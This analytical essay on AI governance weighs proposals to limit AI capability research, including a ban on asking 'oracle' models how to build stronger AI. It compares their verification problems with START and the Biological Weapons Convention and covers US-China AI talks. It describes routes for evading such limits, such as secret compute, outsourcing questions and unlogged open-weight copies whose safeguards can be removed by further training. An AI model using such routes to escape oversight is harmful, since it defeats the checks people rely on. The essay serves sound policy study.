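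Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. He compares such a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weak, because inspectors can count missiles but can only estimate the speed of research. Even with inside access, METR produced estimates for Anthropic that varied too widely to show whether the company had exceeded a limit of twice its earlier pace.

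Amodei would still rather accept a race than restrain American companies for longer than their lead over Chinese projects allows. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that Chinese projects would "pull ahead" if the restraint lasted longer than that.

Rivals responded warmly but gave none of the details that would bind a company. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for an industry-wide slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed work.

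The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Donald Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for superintelligence, his administration's name for AI.) The companies would need his administration's help for most legal routes to a joint limit, so his opposition matters even for an agreement among American firms.

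### Three proposals for states

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but doesn't predict, a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes no treaty and argues that states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

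| Proposal | Forbidden act | Inspection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Advancing past an agreed level during the pause, or training outside audited clusters | Chip counts, data-centre audits and open research | The deal ends, with each side's newest computers within the other's reach |
| MIRI draft | Training above fixed limits, and research that brings superintelligence closer | Chip tracking, plus checks on researchers | Pressure ranging from sanctions to disabling facilities |
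| Threatened sabotage | A bid for dominance through AI | Each state's own spying | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks if those fail |

Plan A pauses frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restarts it in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls it "basically just an arms control deal" that lets research on aligning and controlling AI continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that chip makers would sell only to licensed customers and inspectors from both countries would check the sales. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

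A secret project could still use the remaining chips to ask capability questions. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 100 million used for AI research worldwide. Gan models research speed as rising with the square root of computing power. By that rule, a project with 0.5% of the chips would do research at about 7% of the speed of all the others combined, if its AI models were equally capable.

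A secret project can use an oracle's answers to make up for missing chips. An answer that halves the computing power needed for training has the same effect as doubling the project's chips, and about eight such answers would make up for the whole difference in chips. Plan A tries to make progress through more computing power rather than better algorithms because algorithms are easier for a secret project to obtain.

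Plan A also makes research transparent, so a laboratory that asked a capability question in an audited cluster would have to show inspectors the answer. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could "learn what's scary and stop doing that". But inspectors would learn the dangerous method too. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises how the plan handles things that can be counted, but points out that somebody must still decide whether a rival's ambiguous research result is harmless, which is the judgement a ban on capability questions needs most often.

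The MIRI draft is the only one of the three proposals that would directly ban dangerous research, and the ban would cover many capability questions. The draft needs this ban because its hardware limits would not stop anyone from asking such questions. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, but an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could write about 17,000 long answers a day at the illustrative speeds used earlier.

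The draft would also leave people free to use today's AI, which may already be good enough to give useful answers. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* reports that, given the same limited time, Anthropic's models now clearly beat people at one task in speeding up AI training. Signatories would have to rely on checking on researchers, and they would have to draw the line between forbidden questions and permitted use as precisely as a laboratory's internal rule must.

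Deterrence by sabotage requires no signed agreement, which is its main attraction while governments distrust each other. But it needs a visible target, such as a huge data centre, and a few questions to an existing oracle don't provide one. A state would either miss the questions or attack on suspicion, and an attack based on a false alarm could start a war. Once researchers have an answer, sabotage can only destroy the computers they need to use it, so it is much better suited to stopping the training run that follows than to stopping the question.

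### Counting missiles and failing to find germs

Arms control offers one precedent in which inspectors could count what the treaty limited and another in which the treaty provided for no inspectors.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START, in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, so each side could check much of the other's total by counting launchers, many of which were visible by satellite. Inspectors also visited bases and examined missiles of their choice. The United States and Russia had both met the limits by December 2001.

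The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't mention research and has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard*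 (1999) that he had believed the Americans were cheating as well.

A ban on capability questions looks much more like the Biological Weapons Convention. Permitted and forbidden work need the same staff and equipment, a small site is enough, and whether an activity is allowed may depend on its purpose. The Soviet case suggests that parties could violate a ban without inspection for many years before anyone proved it. It also supports relying on insiders to report violations, since a defector revealed more than outside observation had.

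The main difference from growing bacteria in a flask is that a laboratory can automatically log every question to a declared oracle. Designers can use this to make the ban somewhat more like START, the nuclear arms treaty under which inspectors counted missiles. Instead of judging each question, inspectors could count the copies of the oracle, the chips that run them and the months since each model's training. But a copy of an oracle is easier to hide than a missile, because it needs only a storage device and a server, while a missile needs a launcher, a crew and test flights before anyone can rely on it.

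The United States gave up biological weapons under Richard Nixon in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and later presidents kept to his decision despite the Soviet breach. They could do so because the country still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A laboratory or state whose rival secretly gets a decisive answer from an oracle may have no comparable deterrent.

### Why inspection can threaten the inspected

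Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states seldom agree to limit weapons, though doing so would spare them the expense of an arms race, because inspections that reassure a rival may also help it attack. If reassuring one side takes more inspection than the other can safely allow, they reach no agreement, even if both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in disputes over Iraq's weapons after 1991, in interwar rivalries and in the Cold War.

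An oracle's owner has the same problem. The question log contains secrets, and a tour of the data centre shows where the model is stored and how well the building is protected, which would help a thief. The information is more dangerous if states also rely on threats of sabotage, because a list of declared data centres is also a list of targets.

*Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that it counts the resources used for monitoring but not the danger of exposing secrets. We can add that danger to the example. After a year of the pause, each side is only 0.30 better off than in a race, after subtracting the resources used for inspection, on a scale where control over the future is worth 4. If exposing secrets does 0.30 of harm to each side throughout, the agreement can last only until month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the harm is above 0.64, no agreement is possible even at the start.

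START let the inspected side cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A filter that counts forbidden questions inside the laboratory would similarly limit what inspectors see. Protecting secrets was harder with biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose biodefence work and company secrets. Designers of a ban on questions should expect the same objection and decide what inspectors may take away before negotiating how often they may visit.

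### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but nothing they have announced limits AI research. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments said they would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI, and a treaty would need one definition. China's foreign ministry also told Xinhua that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026), while Trump rejects global rules.

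Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could help both sides recognise dangerous capabilities, but they wouldn't show what either side asks its models. The incident channel may be more useful for a future ban, because both sides could use it to report accidental breaches.

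Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control. Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The promise is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system, than to START, which provided for inspections. It is also less formal than the convention, which is a written treaty.

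Both governments had promised to hold their next formal exchange by November, and it was due on November 27. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that both sides had confirmed the date and that officials were preparing the agenda through the two countries' trade talks. News coverage up to late November confirms that the meeting was planned, but not that it took place. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

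The United States and China are still competing while they talk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. After returning, Trump said that the two countries could work on safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A leader who believes this has a strong reason to cheat on a ban and to expect his rival to cheat.

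The chip dispute also matters for verification. Plan A would trace many existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Bessent says that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it wants to build its own. If China makes more of its own chips, any count of chips will depend more on records from Chinese factories.

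### Actors outside the agreement

Even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would not stop people who already have a capable model from asking it how to build a stronger one. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. Users can question these open-weight models on their own computers, with no log for an inspector to read. They can often remove the safeguards by further training, and the developer can't recall the copies.

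Most of these users lack the computing power to do much with the answers. Suppose a leading laboratory pauses, and an outsider six months behind has 1% of its computing power. By the square-root rule, the outsider progresses at about a tenth of the speed the leader had before the pause, so it would take roughly five years to catch up through its own research. Copying, good answers from the oracle or growing computing power would shorten that time.

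The more immediate danger from outsiders is that they could help a laboratory get around its commitment. A laboratory that had promised not to ask its oracle how to build stronger AI could pay an outside company to ask, or read what hobbyists publish. An agreement should therefore treat an answer obtained from someone else like one from the laboratory's own oracle. It can't sensibly forbid researchers to read public papers, but it can require them to declare any published method they use in training.

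Signatories would also have to decide whether to keep publishing weights. If they publish each new model immediately, limiting what they ask their own newest oracle achieves little, since outsiders can ask it and publish the answers. They could delay publication until a model is old enough that the agreement allows its use for capability research. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, but the delay would keep new models from independent safety researchers, and developers that never signed could still publish theirs.
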